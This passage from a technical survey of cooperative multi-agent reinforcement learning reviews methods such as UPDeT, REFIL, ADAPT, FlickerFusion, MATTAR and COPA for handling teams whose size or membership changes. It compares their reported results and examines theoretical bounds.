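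Identity codes attached to positions in the list make a policy sensitive to the list's order, because a robot listed in a different position gets a different code. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) used a transformer (a network built from self-attention layers) with such codes to train three agents to spread out over three landmarks. Shuffling the list changed about 50 per cent of the agents' preferred actions. A training penalty on order-dependent outputs reduced this to 20 per cent, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19 to 74 per cent.

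With four agents, the same penalty produced a policy in which every agent chose the same action at every step, so shuffling the list never changed their choices. A test of order sensitivity therefore also needs to count how often the agents act differently. In this single run, the policy earned a return of −28.0, compared with −58.4 for the policy trained without the penalty, which suggests that the latter had not learned much either. Leaving out the codes makes the penalty unnecessary, but then two agents that share a network and have identical histories also have identical action probabilities.

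### Actions aimed at an object

The output is harder to design than the input because some actions refer to particular objects. Turning left or moving north means the same thing however many objects are present, so a fixed set of outputs can compute the values of these actions from the pooled vector. But "attack enemy 3" exists only if there is a third enemy, and if that enemy moves to another place in the list, the action's value should move with it.

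Hao and colleagues show that the pooled vector alone is not enough to compute the value of attacking each enemy. Pooling gives the same vector whatever order the enemies are listed in, so later layers that receive only this vector also give the same outputs. When enemies 1 and 2 swap places in the list, the value for "attack enemy 1" does not change, even though it now refers to a different enemy. The output layer must therefore also receive the individual feature vectors.

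In Park and colleagues' network, the value of attacking an enemy depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the agent's information and the other from that enemy's features. Suppose the agent's vector is (1, 2) and the vectors for two enemies are (0.5, 1) and (2, 0). The products are 2.5 and 2, and if the enemies swap places in the list, the products swap too. A third enemy with the vector (1, 1.5) adds a third product, 4, without any new weights. Park and colleagues note that this method requires each action to affect either the agent itself or one other object. Robots in the RWARE warehouse need only the fixed outputs, because none of their five actions involves choosing a target.

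Sharing one set of weights among all objects limits what a network can represent. Hao and colleagues therefore use a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another, to produce separate weights for each object from its features. Their teams won every test battle on almost all the hard and super-hard maps of SMAC. The input layer still treats the objects equally when adding them up, and Park and colleagues object that it cannot emphasise the few that matter. They also classify the design as unsuitable for changing team sizes. A network's output can therefore be independent of the order of the objects even if the network cannot handle a new number of agents.

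### UPDeT's action groups

Most later work on attention over objects in cooperative teams derives from two methods from 2020 and 2021, UPDeT and REFIL. *UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses an approach called policy decoupling, which divides the actions into groups and matches each group to the object it concerns.

In a battle between two teams of three marines, an agent's observation has six vectors: its own, two for its allies and three for its enemies. The network embeds each one with the same layer and adds to the list a vector that carries its memory of earlier steps. Two layers of self-attention then combine information across the list and return one output vector per object. The network computes the values of six basic actions (four moves, stopping and doing nothing) from the agent's own output vector, and the value of attacking each enemy from that enemy's output vector. It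 discards the allies' output vectors because they match no action, but attention has already mixed the allies' information into the other vectors. The agent uses the nine values to choose an action. With five marines on each side, the same weights process ten objects and produce eleven values.

The link between an object and its actions seems to have been essential to UPDeT's success, which attention alone did not explain. Hu and colleagues tried a transformer that merged all the output vectors into one before computing the action values, and it did worse than an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a fixed-length observation and keeps a memory. UPDeT itself also did worse than the recurrent network when they mismatched the enemies and the attack actions.

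When researchers moved trained policies between battles with three and seven marines, UPDeT needed at most a tenth as many further training steps as the recurrent network to reach its final performance. Part of this advantage was unavoidable, because the recurrent network had to start each new battle with untrained input and output layers.

UPDeT compares every object with every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the list's length. Park and colleagues use only the acting agent's query, so 20 objects need 20 scores per attention head instead of 400. They also point out that UPDeT removes only part of QMIX's dependence on a fixed team size. The agents' networks accept any number of objects, but the mixing network that combines their values during training does not.

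### A-QMIX and REFIL

A-QMIX is QMIX with attention in both the agents' networks and the mixing network. In QMIX, a hypernetwork generates the mixing weights from the state. With n agents and a hidden layer of 32 units, the first matrix of mixing weights must have n rows and 32 columns. A-QMIX gives each agent a query over all the objects in the state, so attention returns n vectors of 32 numbers, one for each row. The same hypernetwork can therefore generate a 4 × 32 matrix for four robots and a 6 × 32 matrix for six. The weights remain non-negative, as in QMIX.

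To save time, A-QMIX can process all the agents together from the full list of objects, with the mask hiding what each agent cannot see. This works only if there is one attention layer. Suppose agent 1 sees agent 2, and agent 2 sees agent 3, but agent 1 cannot see agent 3. After one layer, agent 2's vector contains information about agent 3, and a second layer would pass it on to agent 1. UPDeT can use two layers because each agent starts from only the objects in its own observation.

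A-QMIX can train on teams of many sizes, but nothing in its training objective makes it apply what it learned in a small group to a similar group within a larger one. REFIL adds an auxiliary task for this purpose:

1. Draw a number p at random between 0 and 1. Put each object in group 1 with probability p, and otherwise in group 2.
2. Give each agent two masks. One leaves only the visible objects in its own group, and the other leaves only the visible objects in the opposite group.
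3. Run the agent's network once with each mask. This gives two values for the action that the agent actually took.
4. Combine the 2n values from all n agents in a mixing network to get one prediction of the team's return, Q_aux.
5. Train on the ordinary prediction and the imagined one together, with the loss L = (1 − λ)L_Q + λL_aux.

L_Q is the squared error of A-QMIX's usual team value, and L_aux is the squared error of Q_aux against the same kind of target. The experiments used λ = 0.5. Because p is random, every group size from no objects to all of them is equally likely, whereas fixing p at one half would have produced mostly even splits.

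The objects are split into groups only in the training calculation, not in the battle itself. In a battle of eight against eight, two allies and two enemies may end up in the same group, and the network estimates what those allies contribute as if the other twelve units were absent. A similar group of four may have appeared in a smaller battle during training. After training, agents use their ordinary masks and the objects are no longer split.

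REFIL's idea was tested in a game where eight agents, in two teams, had to gather with their teammates in one of six cells. An agent could play perfectly while ignoring the other team. Splitting the objects by true team gave no significant improvement over A-QMIX. Random splits did better, and random splits within the true teams did best. Practice with many different subgroups therefore seems to have helped more than knowing which objects were relevant, though the game is very simple.

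REFIL also outperformed A-QMIX in StarCraft battles with varying numbers and types of unit, up to eight on each side. A-QMIX performed poorly when its attention was replaced with mean pooling. Ten million training steps took about 24 hours with REFIL and about 16 with A-QMIX, because each REFIL update includes two additional passes through the network. When trained only on the imagined splits (λ = 1), the agents learned nothing useful, probably because they still had to act with the full view.

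The network in the StarCraft version can read any number of enemies but can attack only up to a fixed maximum. Each enemy gets a numbered tag, and the network has a fixed number of attack outputs, one per tag. UPDeT's outputs avoid this restriction.

### ADAPT: learning without a central critic

UPDeT and REFIL both train with a function that combines information from the whole team. ADAPT instead gives each agent its own network, which learns only from that agent's observations, actions and rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that this avoids the communication and privacy problems of collecting all the agents' data in one place.

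Its learning rule comes from I2Q, a 2022 method for handling changes in teammates' behaviour. Besides the action value Q(τ, u) for history τ and action u, each agent learns a history value V(τ) and a transition value Q_ss(τ, τ′). The transition value estimates the return from moving to the next history τ′ when the whole team follows the best joint policy. It is a steadier target because it does not depend on the teammates' current behaviour. Training moves V towards Q_ss, and Q towards a blend of V at the next history and an older copy of Q for the current history and action.

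The network embeds each object and passes it through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a memory of that object from step to step. Self-attention then relates the objects to one another. One output head averages the resulting vectors and computes the values of actions such as moving. The other head takes each object's vector separately and computes the values of actions aimed at that object. The agent picks the action with the highest value across both heads. Because each object has its own memory, the agent must recognise which object is which between steps. Hu and colleagues tried both a shared memory and one per object in UPDeT. The shared memory learned faster, but the final results were almost the same.

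ADAPT's additional training signal is the dynamic-consistency loss. At each step, the algorithm measures how much the observation, the GRU output and the attention output have changed, takes the average size of each change over the objects, and normalises it. Writing these sizes as Δo, Δh and Δa, the loss is

L_DC = ξ [ mean H(Δo, Δh) + mean H(Δo, Δa) ],

where ξ sets its importance. H is the Huber loss, which is half the squared difference for small differences and grows only linearly for large ones. If a robot waits in a quiet corridor and another then comes round the corner, the observation barely changes for several steps and then changes sharply. The loss pushes the internal vectors to do the same. It compares only the sizes of the changes, however, so a fast-moving object that has no bearing on the task also pushes them to change. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison without this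 loss, which leaves its contribution unknown.

Separate training creates another problem. If three agents have learned three different policies, which of them should five agents use? In one solution, every trained network proposes an action for each agent and the majority wins, with a random choice if there is no majority. Zhang and colleagues propose a score called FINE (Foresight INdex for multi-agEnt) instead. For the policy k at step t, it is

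Fₖ = max Qₖ(now) / max Qₖ(start of episode).

The agent takes the action proposed by the policy with the highest score, which is the current value of the policy's best action divided by its value at the start of the episode. If policy A's value fell from 20 to 15 and policy B's fell from 10 to 9, A's score is 0.75 and B's is 0.9, so the agent follows B even though A's current value is higher. Dividing by the starting value corrects for networks that overestimate everything by the same factor.

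Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score as foresight. If the estimates are accurate, the value at the start equals the discounted rewards collected so far, C, plus the discounted value of what remains, and therefore

Fₖ = (1 − C / max Qₖ(start)) / γᵗ.

A high score then means that most of the expected return is still to come. This argument is weaker than it looks because all the policies advise the same agent in the same episode, so C is the same for each. If every estimate satisfied the equation and C was positive, the policy with the highest starting value would always get the highest score, and that policy may just be the most optimistic one. The case for FINE therefore depends on its results. FINE also requires each agent to store and run every trained network, and the ratio makes little sense when values are negative.

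A variant called ADAPT-share avoids the choice. During training, the agents exchange gradients (the calculated adjustments to their weights), and each agent applies the sum. They never exchange observations, but they end up with identical networks, so any number of new agents can use a copy.

### ADAPT's zero-shot results

On four SMAC maps that stayed the same between training and testing, ADAPT won about as often as I2Q or more often. The largest difference was on a map where five marines face six, where ADAPT won 86 per cent of battles and I2Q won 40 per cent. For the zero-shot tests, Zhang and colleagues trained teams of three or five marines against equal numbers and then ran them in larger battles. They compared ADAPT with UPDeT and OPT, another transformer method, and ran OPT both in its original form and without central training.

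| Method | Win rate, 3 marines to 5 | Win rate, 5 marines to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT with FINE | 47.2% | 85.8% |
| ADAPT with voting | 43.1% | 73.4% |
| UPDeT | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| OPT, central training | 15.1% | 80.1% |
| OPT, no central training | 13.2% | 20.2% |

ADAPT won about 98 per cent of battles on both training maps, so its win rate halved when the number of marines rose from three to five. It still did better than the other methods. The UPDeT figures come from the 2021 paper, and differences in training or tuning may explain part of ADAPT's lead over UPDeT.

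The other test is a chase in the Multi-Particle Environment, a simulator with simple moving discs. The agents are predators that win by catching every prey at least once. Zhang and colleagues trained teams with three prey and three predators, or with two prey and four predators, and tested each team on six new combinations with up to 20 prey and 20 predators. The averages below weight the six combinations equally.

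| Method | Trained on 3 prey, 3 predators: training map | New maps, average | Trained on 2 prey, 4 predators: training map | New maps, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT with FINE | 98.4% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| ADAPT with voting | 98.4% | 77.2% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| ADAPT-share | 96.0% | 80.6% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| UPDeT | 100.0% | 79.9% | 92.8% | 52.3% |
| OPT, central training | 98.3% | 79.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |

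ADAPT with FINE beat UPDeT on 11 of the 12 new maps and OPT on 10. The advantage of FINE over voting is less certain. FINE won on 9 of the 12 maps, but its average was slightly lower than voting's after training with two prey and four predators. After the same training, OPT won 83 per cent of episodes with 20 prey and 20 predators, while ADAPT won 67 per cent. Training scores predicted results on the new maps poorly. After training with two prey and four predators, ADAPT with FINE had a lower win rate than UPDeT on the training map but a much higher one on the new maps.

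The chase is a fairly weak test of teamwork, because the prey move at random unless they leave the arena, and a single predator can make a catch. The only actions are staying still and moving in four directions, so the chase does not use the head for actions aimed at objects. Only the SMAC battles test that head, and the largest change there was from three marines on each side to five.

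## Policies in larger teams than they were trained in

A network that reads lists of objects can run in a larger team than it trained in, because none of its weight tables depends on the length of the list. But this does not guarantee that it will act well there. ADAPT's win rate, for example, halved when the policy moved from three marines a side to five. ADAPT won nearly all five-a-side battles after training on them directly, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

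### Where the loss comes from

Attention spreads its weight more thinly as the list gets longer. Suppose that one object matters and has a score of 3, while the other n − 1 objects have scores of 0. The softmax gives the important object a weight of

e³ / (e³ + n − 1),

which is 0.87 among 4 objects, 0.69 among 10 and 0.29 among 50. With 50 objects, most of the weight therefore goes to objects that don't matter. To keep its weight at 0.87, the important object would need a score of about 5.8. But in a single attention layer, the score depends only on the agent's query and that object's key, so it does not rise when other objects arrive.

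The size of this effect depends on how sharply the network has learned to attend. A score of 10 would still give the object a weight of 0.998 among 50. Training with four objects does little to push the score that high, because a score of 3 already gives the object most of the weight. *FlickerFusion* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the loss in larger groups to the larger attention matrix, but does not measure how much weight the relevant objects lose.

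In networks that add up the object vectors, the totals grow with the number of objects, as already described for Deep Sets. Averaging the vectors keeps the values within the range seen in training but can hide rare objects. For example, if a "broken" feature is 1 for a neighbour that has broken down and 0 for the rest, one breakdown gives an average of 0.25 among four neighbours but only 0.02 among 50, which the later layers may treat as no breakdown.

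Even a network that processes the longer list perfectly may have learned the wrong strategy for a larger team. Two robots in a warehouse can usually take the shortest route, but 20 robots doing the same may jam the main corridor. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Visibility-based Persistent Monitoring*, Chen, Baskaran and colleagues (2020) trained agents to watch a 50 × 50 grid, where the team's penalty for each cell grows the longer it goes unseen. Each agent sees at most a 25 × 25 square. On an open map, four agents learned to tour the grid, while ten learned to stay almost still.

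The areas of the squares may explain this. Four squares contain 2,500 cells, exactly as many as the map, so any overlap or obstacle leaves a gap that an agent has to visit. Ten squares contain 6,250 cells, but an agent trained only in a team of four would have had little reason to learn to stay still. A planner that always sent the agents round a fixed tour performed worse relative to the learned policies as the team grew.

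### Action collapse

Larger teams also have to divide the work among more agents. In action collapse, all the agents choose the same action instead. Thakur and Singhal measure it by the share of steps on which this happens, and by diversity, which is the number of different actions chosen at a step divided by the number of agents. Under complete collapse, diversity is 1/3 in a team of three and 1/4 in a team of four.

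Complete collapse occurred in the experiments that penalised order-dependent outputs. The penalty compares the network's outputs for a list with its outputs for the same list shuffled, after restoring those outputs to the original order. It is zero if the network handles every order correctly, but also if the network gives every agent the same outputs regardless of observations, so training can reduce the penalty without improving coordination.

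The table gives the results for four agents, with one training run per row.

| Weight of the penalty | Return | Preferred actions changed by shuffling | Steps on which all four act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −58.4 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.00025 | −65.0 | 37% | 29% |
| 0.0005 | −43.1 | 12% | 81% |
| 0.001 | −66.7 | 31% | 58% |
| 0.01 | −28.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | −82.0 | 0% | 100% |

With four agents, no setting gave both varied actions and low sensitivity to order. The best and worst returns both came from fully collapsed policies, so the return alone does not show whether a policy has collapsed. With three agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 had left some variety. Even without the penalty, the four agents acted alike three times as often as the three agents did. Thakur and Singhal trained a new policy for each team size, so their results show that a training setting chosen for three agents can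 fail with four, but not how a trained policy performs in a larger team.

Weakening the penalty reduces collapse but increases sensitivity to order. Thakur and Singhal also tried rewarding agents for having different action probabilities. With three agents and a penalty weight of 0.05, this lowered the share of identical steps only from 88 to 83 per cent, and the average return fell from −34 to −48. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Thakur and Singhal suggest combining networks that ignore order by design with training objectives that assign agents to landmarks, but they did not test either. Forcing actions to differ would be wrong whenever two agents need to move in the same direction.

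### FlickerFusion: hiding the extra objects

FlickerFusion keeps each agent's list of observed objects within its training length by hiding some of the objects. Suppose a policy trained with at most four adversaries meets seven. At each step, every agent independently picks three adversaries at random and leaves them out of its observation. An agent sees a given adversary with probability 4/7 at each step, and misses it for three steps in a row with probability (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent. Agents can use their histories to combine these partial views over time. To prepare the policy for this, training varies the number of objects between episodes and hides a random number of them at each step.

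Koh and colleagues tested generalisation to larger teams in Tag, a game where agents must avoid adversaries that move towards the nearest agent. Training used up to four agents and four adversaries. The tests began with five of each, and one or two more agents or adversaries joined during the episode. Each collision subtracts 2 points, so the best score in the table, −2.1, is equivalent to about one collision in 200 steps.

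| Method | Return when agents arrive | Return when adversaries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A-QMIX with FlickerFusion | −2.1 | −9.4 |
| A-QMIX | −14.4 | −26.6 |
| QMIX with FlickerFusion | −18.8 | −33.7 |
| QMIX | −41.6 | −62.5 |
| REFIL | −9.3 | −15.2 |
| UPDeT | −129.5 | −128.8 |

Koh and colleagues ran two such tests in each of six games. A version of FlickerFusion came first in 10 of the 12 tests, and adding FlickerFusion improved QMIX or A-QMIX in 22 of 24 comparisons. With FlickerFusion added, QMIX, which uses an ordinary network, did better than A-QMIX, which uses attention, in 8 of the 12 tests. Attention's ability to accept a list of any length was therefore not a consistent advantage once FlickerFusion had limited the length.

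Hiding a random number of objects instead of exactly the excess made QMIX do worse in all 12 tests and lowered its return in Tag from −18.8 to −204.9 when agents arrived. A-QMIX did worse in only eight, which fits its network's ability to process the extra objects with already trained weights.

Hiding objects from an agent may remove one that it needs to see. A warehouse robot that leaves an oncoming neighbour out of its observation for even one step may drive into it. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that FlickerFusion can perform worse when every object matters, though they did not test this. In Koh and colleagues' games, each agent can see the whole arena apart from the hidden objects, so it has many chances to notice an object before it comes close. A robot in a building where it could see only a few cells ahead would have less time to recover from missing one.

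### MATTAR: training on several team sizes

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed MATTAR in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling*. MATTAR trains one policy on several battles, some with different team sizes, and gives that policy a vector that identifies the battle. Each training battle has a fixed vector at right angles to the others. A hypernetwork turns this vector into the weights of a model that predicts the next state, the next observations and the reward.

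For a new battle, MATTAR freezes the networks and looks for the mixture of known vectors that gives the best predictions:

z = μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + … + μₘzₘ,

where the weights μ are non-negative and sum to 1. The policy then receives z as an input. Finding the mixture takes 50,000 steps in the new battle, so this is few-shot adaptation, even though the policy's own weights do not change.

In one series of StarCraft battles, MATTAR trained with teams of five and eight units. It then won 99 per cent of battles with seven units a side, 73 per cent with 11 a side, and 14 per cent when its 11 units faced 12. UPDeT, trained on whichever single battle gave the best result in each test, won 98, 29 and 0 per cent. Some of MATTAR's advantage may come from training on three battles instead of one. Across all three series, only two of the 21 unseen battles, those with 11 units on the agents' side, used a larger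 team than any in training. The other 19 mostly tested new opponents and team sizes within the training range.

Qin and colleagues also replaced the task vector with zeros. The win rate fell from 73 to 1 per cent with 11 units a side, but it also fell from 100 to 15 per cent on a training battle with five units a side. The policy had never received a vector of zeros, so this experiment shows that it depends on a familiar vector. It gives less evidence that finding the right mixture makes transfer work.

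For ten marines against twelve, MATTAR gave weights of 0.43 each to the battles of five against five and ten against eleven. Qin and colleagues suggest that the smaller battle's policy is useful because large battles break up into local fights of about five a side. The method works only if the new task resembles a mixture of old ones. If congestion appears only in teams larger than any in training, there may be no mixture of the training vectors that represents it.

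### MaskMA: training with random gaps in attention

In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to imitate logs of expert play on 11 StarCraft maps with different team sizes. During training, they blocked a random share of the attention links between units, from none to all, so that the network practised with different amounts of information about other units. Like UPDeT, the transformer computes the value of a targeted action from the target's vector, but it combines this with the acting unit's vector.

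MaskMA won 77.8 per cent of battles on 60 unseen maps when each agent used only what it could see. MADT, an earlier transformer that also learns from logs, won 43.7 per cent. MaskMA won 74 per cent on maps with at most 10 units and 79 per cent on maps with more than 20. Comparing these groups doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar battle sizes, because one of the training maps had 66 units.

The masking experiments used only the training maps, so the effect of masking on larger teams remains unmeasured. Whether or not it was trained with random masking, the network won 91 per cent of battles when every agent could attend to the whole battle. When agents had only their own limited views, it won 42 per cent if trained without masking and 89 per cent if trained with it. Masking thus almost removed the loss caused by training with a full view and acting with a partial one.

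Liu and colleagues also added an eighth marine to a team of seven during battles against nine. The team won none of its battles without the extra marine, 80 per cent when it arrived a fifth of the way through, and 11 per cent when it arrived four-fifths of the way through. The network could use a new teammate immediately, although its training had already included battles of eight against nine.

### Copying one policy to every agent

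ADAPT chooses among separately trained policies at every step. A simpler option is to pick one in advance. In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) train four agents separately, then copy one of the four policies to every agent in a team of another size. Their agents collect objects on a 49 × 25 grid and avoid collisions. Each agent receives a map of the region it should work in and another that adds up its teammates' regions.

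An earlier version of the network had a separate layer of input for each agent's position, so the input grew with the team. The new version marks all nearby agents on a single layer, so the input always has three layers. The two versions learned about equally well with four agents. Agents with copied policies can still behave differently because they receive different instructions and observations. An agent free to work anywhere concentrated on the half of the grid that its teammates were not covering.

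| Team size | Reward with individually trained policies | Reward with one copied policy | Best reward after retraining the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | Not tested |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | 161.4 |

The team size stayed the same in the four-agent test, so the 7 per cent fall in reward shows the effect of copying alone. Reward probably fell because the team lost the specialisation of its separate policies. Individually trained agents tended to divide an assigned region among themselves, while agents with copied policies spread evenly across it.

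With five agents, the copied policy came within 4 per cent of the individually trained team. This overstates how well it transferred, because that team was not a strong reference. When Takahagi and colleagues trained the best source policy further with five agents, the team reached a better score (161.4) after 20,000 episodes than the individually trained team had after 50,000. The copied policy scored 13 per cent below that. With three agents, the copied policy's 13 per cent gain over individual training is also partly due to training time, since it had trained for 30,000 episodes and the three-agent policies for only 10,000.

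Even the individually trained teams gained less from each extra agent. They collected about 39 objects per agent in a team of three, 36 in a team of four and 30 in a team of five. All but one of the agents had instructions to work in the same half of the grid, so crowding may explain part of the decline. For teams of six and eight, the paper gives only maps of where the agents collected objects, which show that the agents largely followed their instructions but not how much performance the teams lost.

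### What theory can guarantee

One theoretical approach, the mean-field approximation, replaces the other agents' individual states with the share of agents in each state. Suppose each robot is independently in the loading zone with probability 0.25. The actual share of robots there varies around 0.25 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / N), which is 0.22 for 4 robots and 0.04 for 100. The share is therefore almost fixed in a large team. If rewards and transitions also change smoothly with the shares, the error in the approximation's predicted return shrinks as the team grows.

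The approximation assumes that the agents are interchangeable and affect one another only through these shares. It fails when one agent has a large effect on its own. A robot that stops in the only corridor is 1 per cent of a team of 100, but it can block all the others. The shares also leave out the size of the team. If a quarter of the robots are in the loading zone, a policy that receives only shares gets the same input for 8 robots as for 80, even though 80 may not fit. The guarantee is weakest for small teams, so it gives little assurance about moving from four agents to six, the scale of many of the experiments.

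Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, instead allow agents to differ. Each agent i has an ability vector cᵢ, made up of d non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and an influence weight aᵢ. The influence weights also sum to 1 across the team. The main results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the agents' abilities,

R(s) = Σ aᵢ (cᵢ · W s),

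where W is a fixed matrix, and that the transition probabilities have the same form. If a new agent joins with ability c_new and influence a_new, the others' influence shrinks to make room. The best achievable return V then changes by at most

|V_new − V_old| ≤ K a_new ‖c̄ − c_new‖,

where c̄ is the old team's average ability, weighted by influence. The double bars mean the largest difference in any single ability. The constant is K = (s_max + γ d V_mid) / (γ(1 − γ)), where s_max is the largest total of the entries of W s, ignoring their signs, and V_mid is half the highest achievable return.

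For example, a team might have an average ability of 0.5 for both speed and lifting, and a new robot with abilities of 0.9 and 0.1 might join with an influence of 0.2. The bound is then K × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08K. If rewards can be as high as 1 per step and γ is 0.9, K can be about 122, and the return can change by at most 9.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, K can be about 10,200 and the bound is 816, although the return cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore puts almost no limit on the change in the first case and none in the second. It is useful only when the new robot is very similar to the team's average or has very little influence.

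If the new robot exactly matches the team's average ability, the bound is zero, so under the linear assumption adding it never changes the best achievable return. In a real warehouse, the same robot might deliver many more shelves or cause a traffic jam. The model includes neither effect because it depends on the team's average ability, not the number of robots.

A related bound limits the loss from reusing an old policy after the agents' abilities change. The loss is at most 2K times the weighted difference in abilities, plus a similar term if the agents' influence changes. Mahajan and colleagues tested their bounds on a fruit-gathering task where each agent values the types of fruit differently, and the measured differences stayed within the bounds. They also extended the analysis to rewards that change smoothly with ability, and to rewards and dynamics that are only approximately linear,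 which adds an error term.

Another of their tasks has a reward that breaks the linear assumption. Four predators hunt prey on a grid, and a prey with a health of 5 can be caught only if the predators attacking it have a combined strength of at least 5. If their combined strength is 4, the team receives a penalty, so a small difference in one agent's ability can turn a catch into a penalty. Telling the agents one another's strengths helped them in new combinations of predators with strengths seen in training. When the tests also included predators with strengths not seen in training, agents without this information did slightly better.

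## Coaches, group leaders and messages for teams whose membership changes

A warehouse robot may leave to recharge mid-shift, and a faster one may take its place. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) calls this agent openness, and distinguishes it from changes in the tasks and changes in the abilities or goals of existing agents. The remaining robots may need to change what they do, even if they can't see the newcomer. Some methods therefore use a coach, a group leader or messages from teammates to give agents information beyond what they observe themselves.

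### A one-step game that local views cannot solve

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, use a small game to show why local views can be insufficient. Each agent a has a skill cₐ and either does a job (uₐ = 1) or leaves it (uₐ = 0). The team's reward is

R = max (cₐuₐ) + 1 − Σ uₐ,

which is the highest skill among those who act, plus 1, minus the number who act. A lone agent of skill 3 earns 3 by acting and 1 by staying idle. If an agent of skill 5 joins, the team earns 5 when only the newcomer acts and 4 when both do. (The example needs skills above 1, because a lone agent of skill 0.5 would earn more by doing nothing.)

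The first agent should therefore stop when the newcomer arrives, but its observation has not changed. A fixed team could learn by trial and error who should act, but when membership changes, the answer depends on who is present. Suppose two agents each have a skill of 3 or 5 with equal probability. They can average 4.5 if both know both skills. If each knows only its own, no pair of policies averages more than 4, which they can reach if one agent always acts and the other never does.

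Messages between neighbours help, but they take time to spread. In a line of five robots, each able to message only its immediate neighbours, a message from one end takes four steps to reach the other.

### COPA: a coach with a full view

Liu and colleagues' method, COPA, adds a coach that sees the full state. Every T steps, the coach's attention network processes the features of all the objects and samples a strategy vector z for each player. The player then chooses its actions from its own history and its latest vector. Training follows A-QMIX, the version of QMIX with attention, except that the mixing network also uses the coach's summary of the state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that COPA does not strictly follow decentralised execution, because the players still need the coach after training.

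A player could learn to ignore its vector. To discourage this, COPA adds a variational term, in which another network, q, tries to identify the vector from the player's later behaviour. Training maximises

λ₁ E[log q(z | ζ, s)] + λ₂ H(z | s),

where s is the state when the coach chose the vector and ζ is the record of what the player saw and did until the next one. The first part is high when the player's behaviour reveals which strategy it received. A coach could achieve this trivially by always sending the same vector, so the second part, the entropy H, rewards variety.

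The coach can also save messages. It compares each new vector with the one the player already has, and sends it only if the distance between them is at least β. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting team value is within

2(nηβ + κ) / (1 − γ)

of the optimum. Here n is the number of players, η is the sensitivity of the team's value to a change in one strategy, and κ is the error in the learned values. With five players, η = 0.1, β = 2, γ = 0.99 and no error, the limit is 200. That is more than COPA's entire score with five players in the main experiment, so the case for skipping messages depends on the experiments and not on the proof.

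### What the coach adds

In the main experiment, agents collect three kinds of resource, carry them home and catch an occasional invader. Agents differ in speed and in their efficiency with each resource, and each sees only 0.2 units around itself on a map 1.8 units wide. Liu and colleagues trained teams of two to four agents and tested them zero-shot in teams of five and teams of six. In a third test, an agent joined or left every 8 to 12 steps, and the team size stayed between two and six.

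| Method | 5 agents | 6 agents | Changing team | Communication frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, β = 0 | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 | 25% |
| COPA, β = 3 | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 | 13% |
| COPA, β = 8 | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 | 4% |
| A-QMIX, full view at every step | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 | 100% |
| A-QMIX, full view every fourth step | 93.1 | 104.2 | 68.9 | 25% |
| A-QMIX, own view only | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 | 0% |
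| REFIL, own view only | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 | 0% |
| Hand-written rule | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 | Not applicable |

The hand-written rule sends each agent to the resource it collects best and sends the nearest agent after the invader. COPA beat the rule in every test. It also scored higher with six agents than with five, but more agents collect more resources under almost any policy, so the increase is not evidence of good generalisation. From five agents to six, the rule's score rose by 24 per cent and COPA's by 16 per cent, so the ratio of COPA's score to the rule's fell from 1.52 to 1.43. Liu and colleagues did not train a team from the start with five or six agents, so they could not measure how much return COPA lost in the larger teams.

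Most of COPA's advantage over ordinary A-QMIX seems to come from the extra information, since giving every A-QMIX agent the full view closed 77 per cent of the gap with five agents. The remainder probably depends on the variational term, because COPA without it did about as well in training as A-QMIX with the full view. The form of the information also matters. A strategy vector every fourth step helped a great deal, while a full view at the same interval barely helped A-QMIX. T = 4 worked best of the intervals tested, which ranged from 2 to 24 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the coach helps agents behave consistently over time, which would explain why more frequent instructions were worse.

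More information can even make players do worse. In a second game, where robots put out fires on a 10 × 10 grid, Liu and colleagues trained with three to five robots and tested with two to eight. A-QMIX and REFIL did worse with the full view than with a partial one, while COPA did better than both, even when its messages were sent at 15 per cent of the full rate. Letting the COPA players see further also lowered their test scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that a full view makes learning harder for the players, in which case it may be better to give it only to the coach.

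COPA won only 26 per cent of StarCraft battles on one set of maps and 12 per cent on another, compared with 13 and 6 per cent for REFIL. Liu and colleagues had made the battles harder by scattering the agents in separate groups and limiting their sight. REFIL with a periodic full view won 22 and 9 per cent, but its results on the first set varied by about 8 points between training runs, so COPA's lead over it there is uncertain. Training and testing used the same team sizes, three to eight units, so these battles do not test generalisation to new sizes. When the coach sent only 4 per cent of possible messages, COPA's win rate on the first set was 14 per cent, little better than REFIL's 13 per cent, although Liu and colleagues describe this performance as still strong.

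### SOG: leaders from within the team

Shao, Lou and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), object that a coach in contact with every agent is often unavailable in practice. In their example of an alternative, three agents must press three buttons at the same moment. Two of the buttons are ten metres apart, the third is halfway between them, and each agent can see up to six metres. The agents at the ends cannot see each other, but the one in the middle sees both and can coordinate them.

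Their method, SOG, forms temporary groups every T steps:

1. Some agents become conductors and invite every agent within sight.
2. Each invited agent replies to one conductor, chosen at random if it has several invitations, with a short message computed from its observation.
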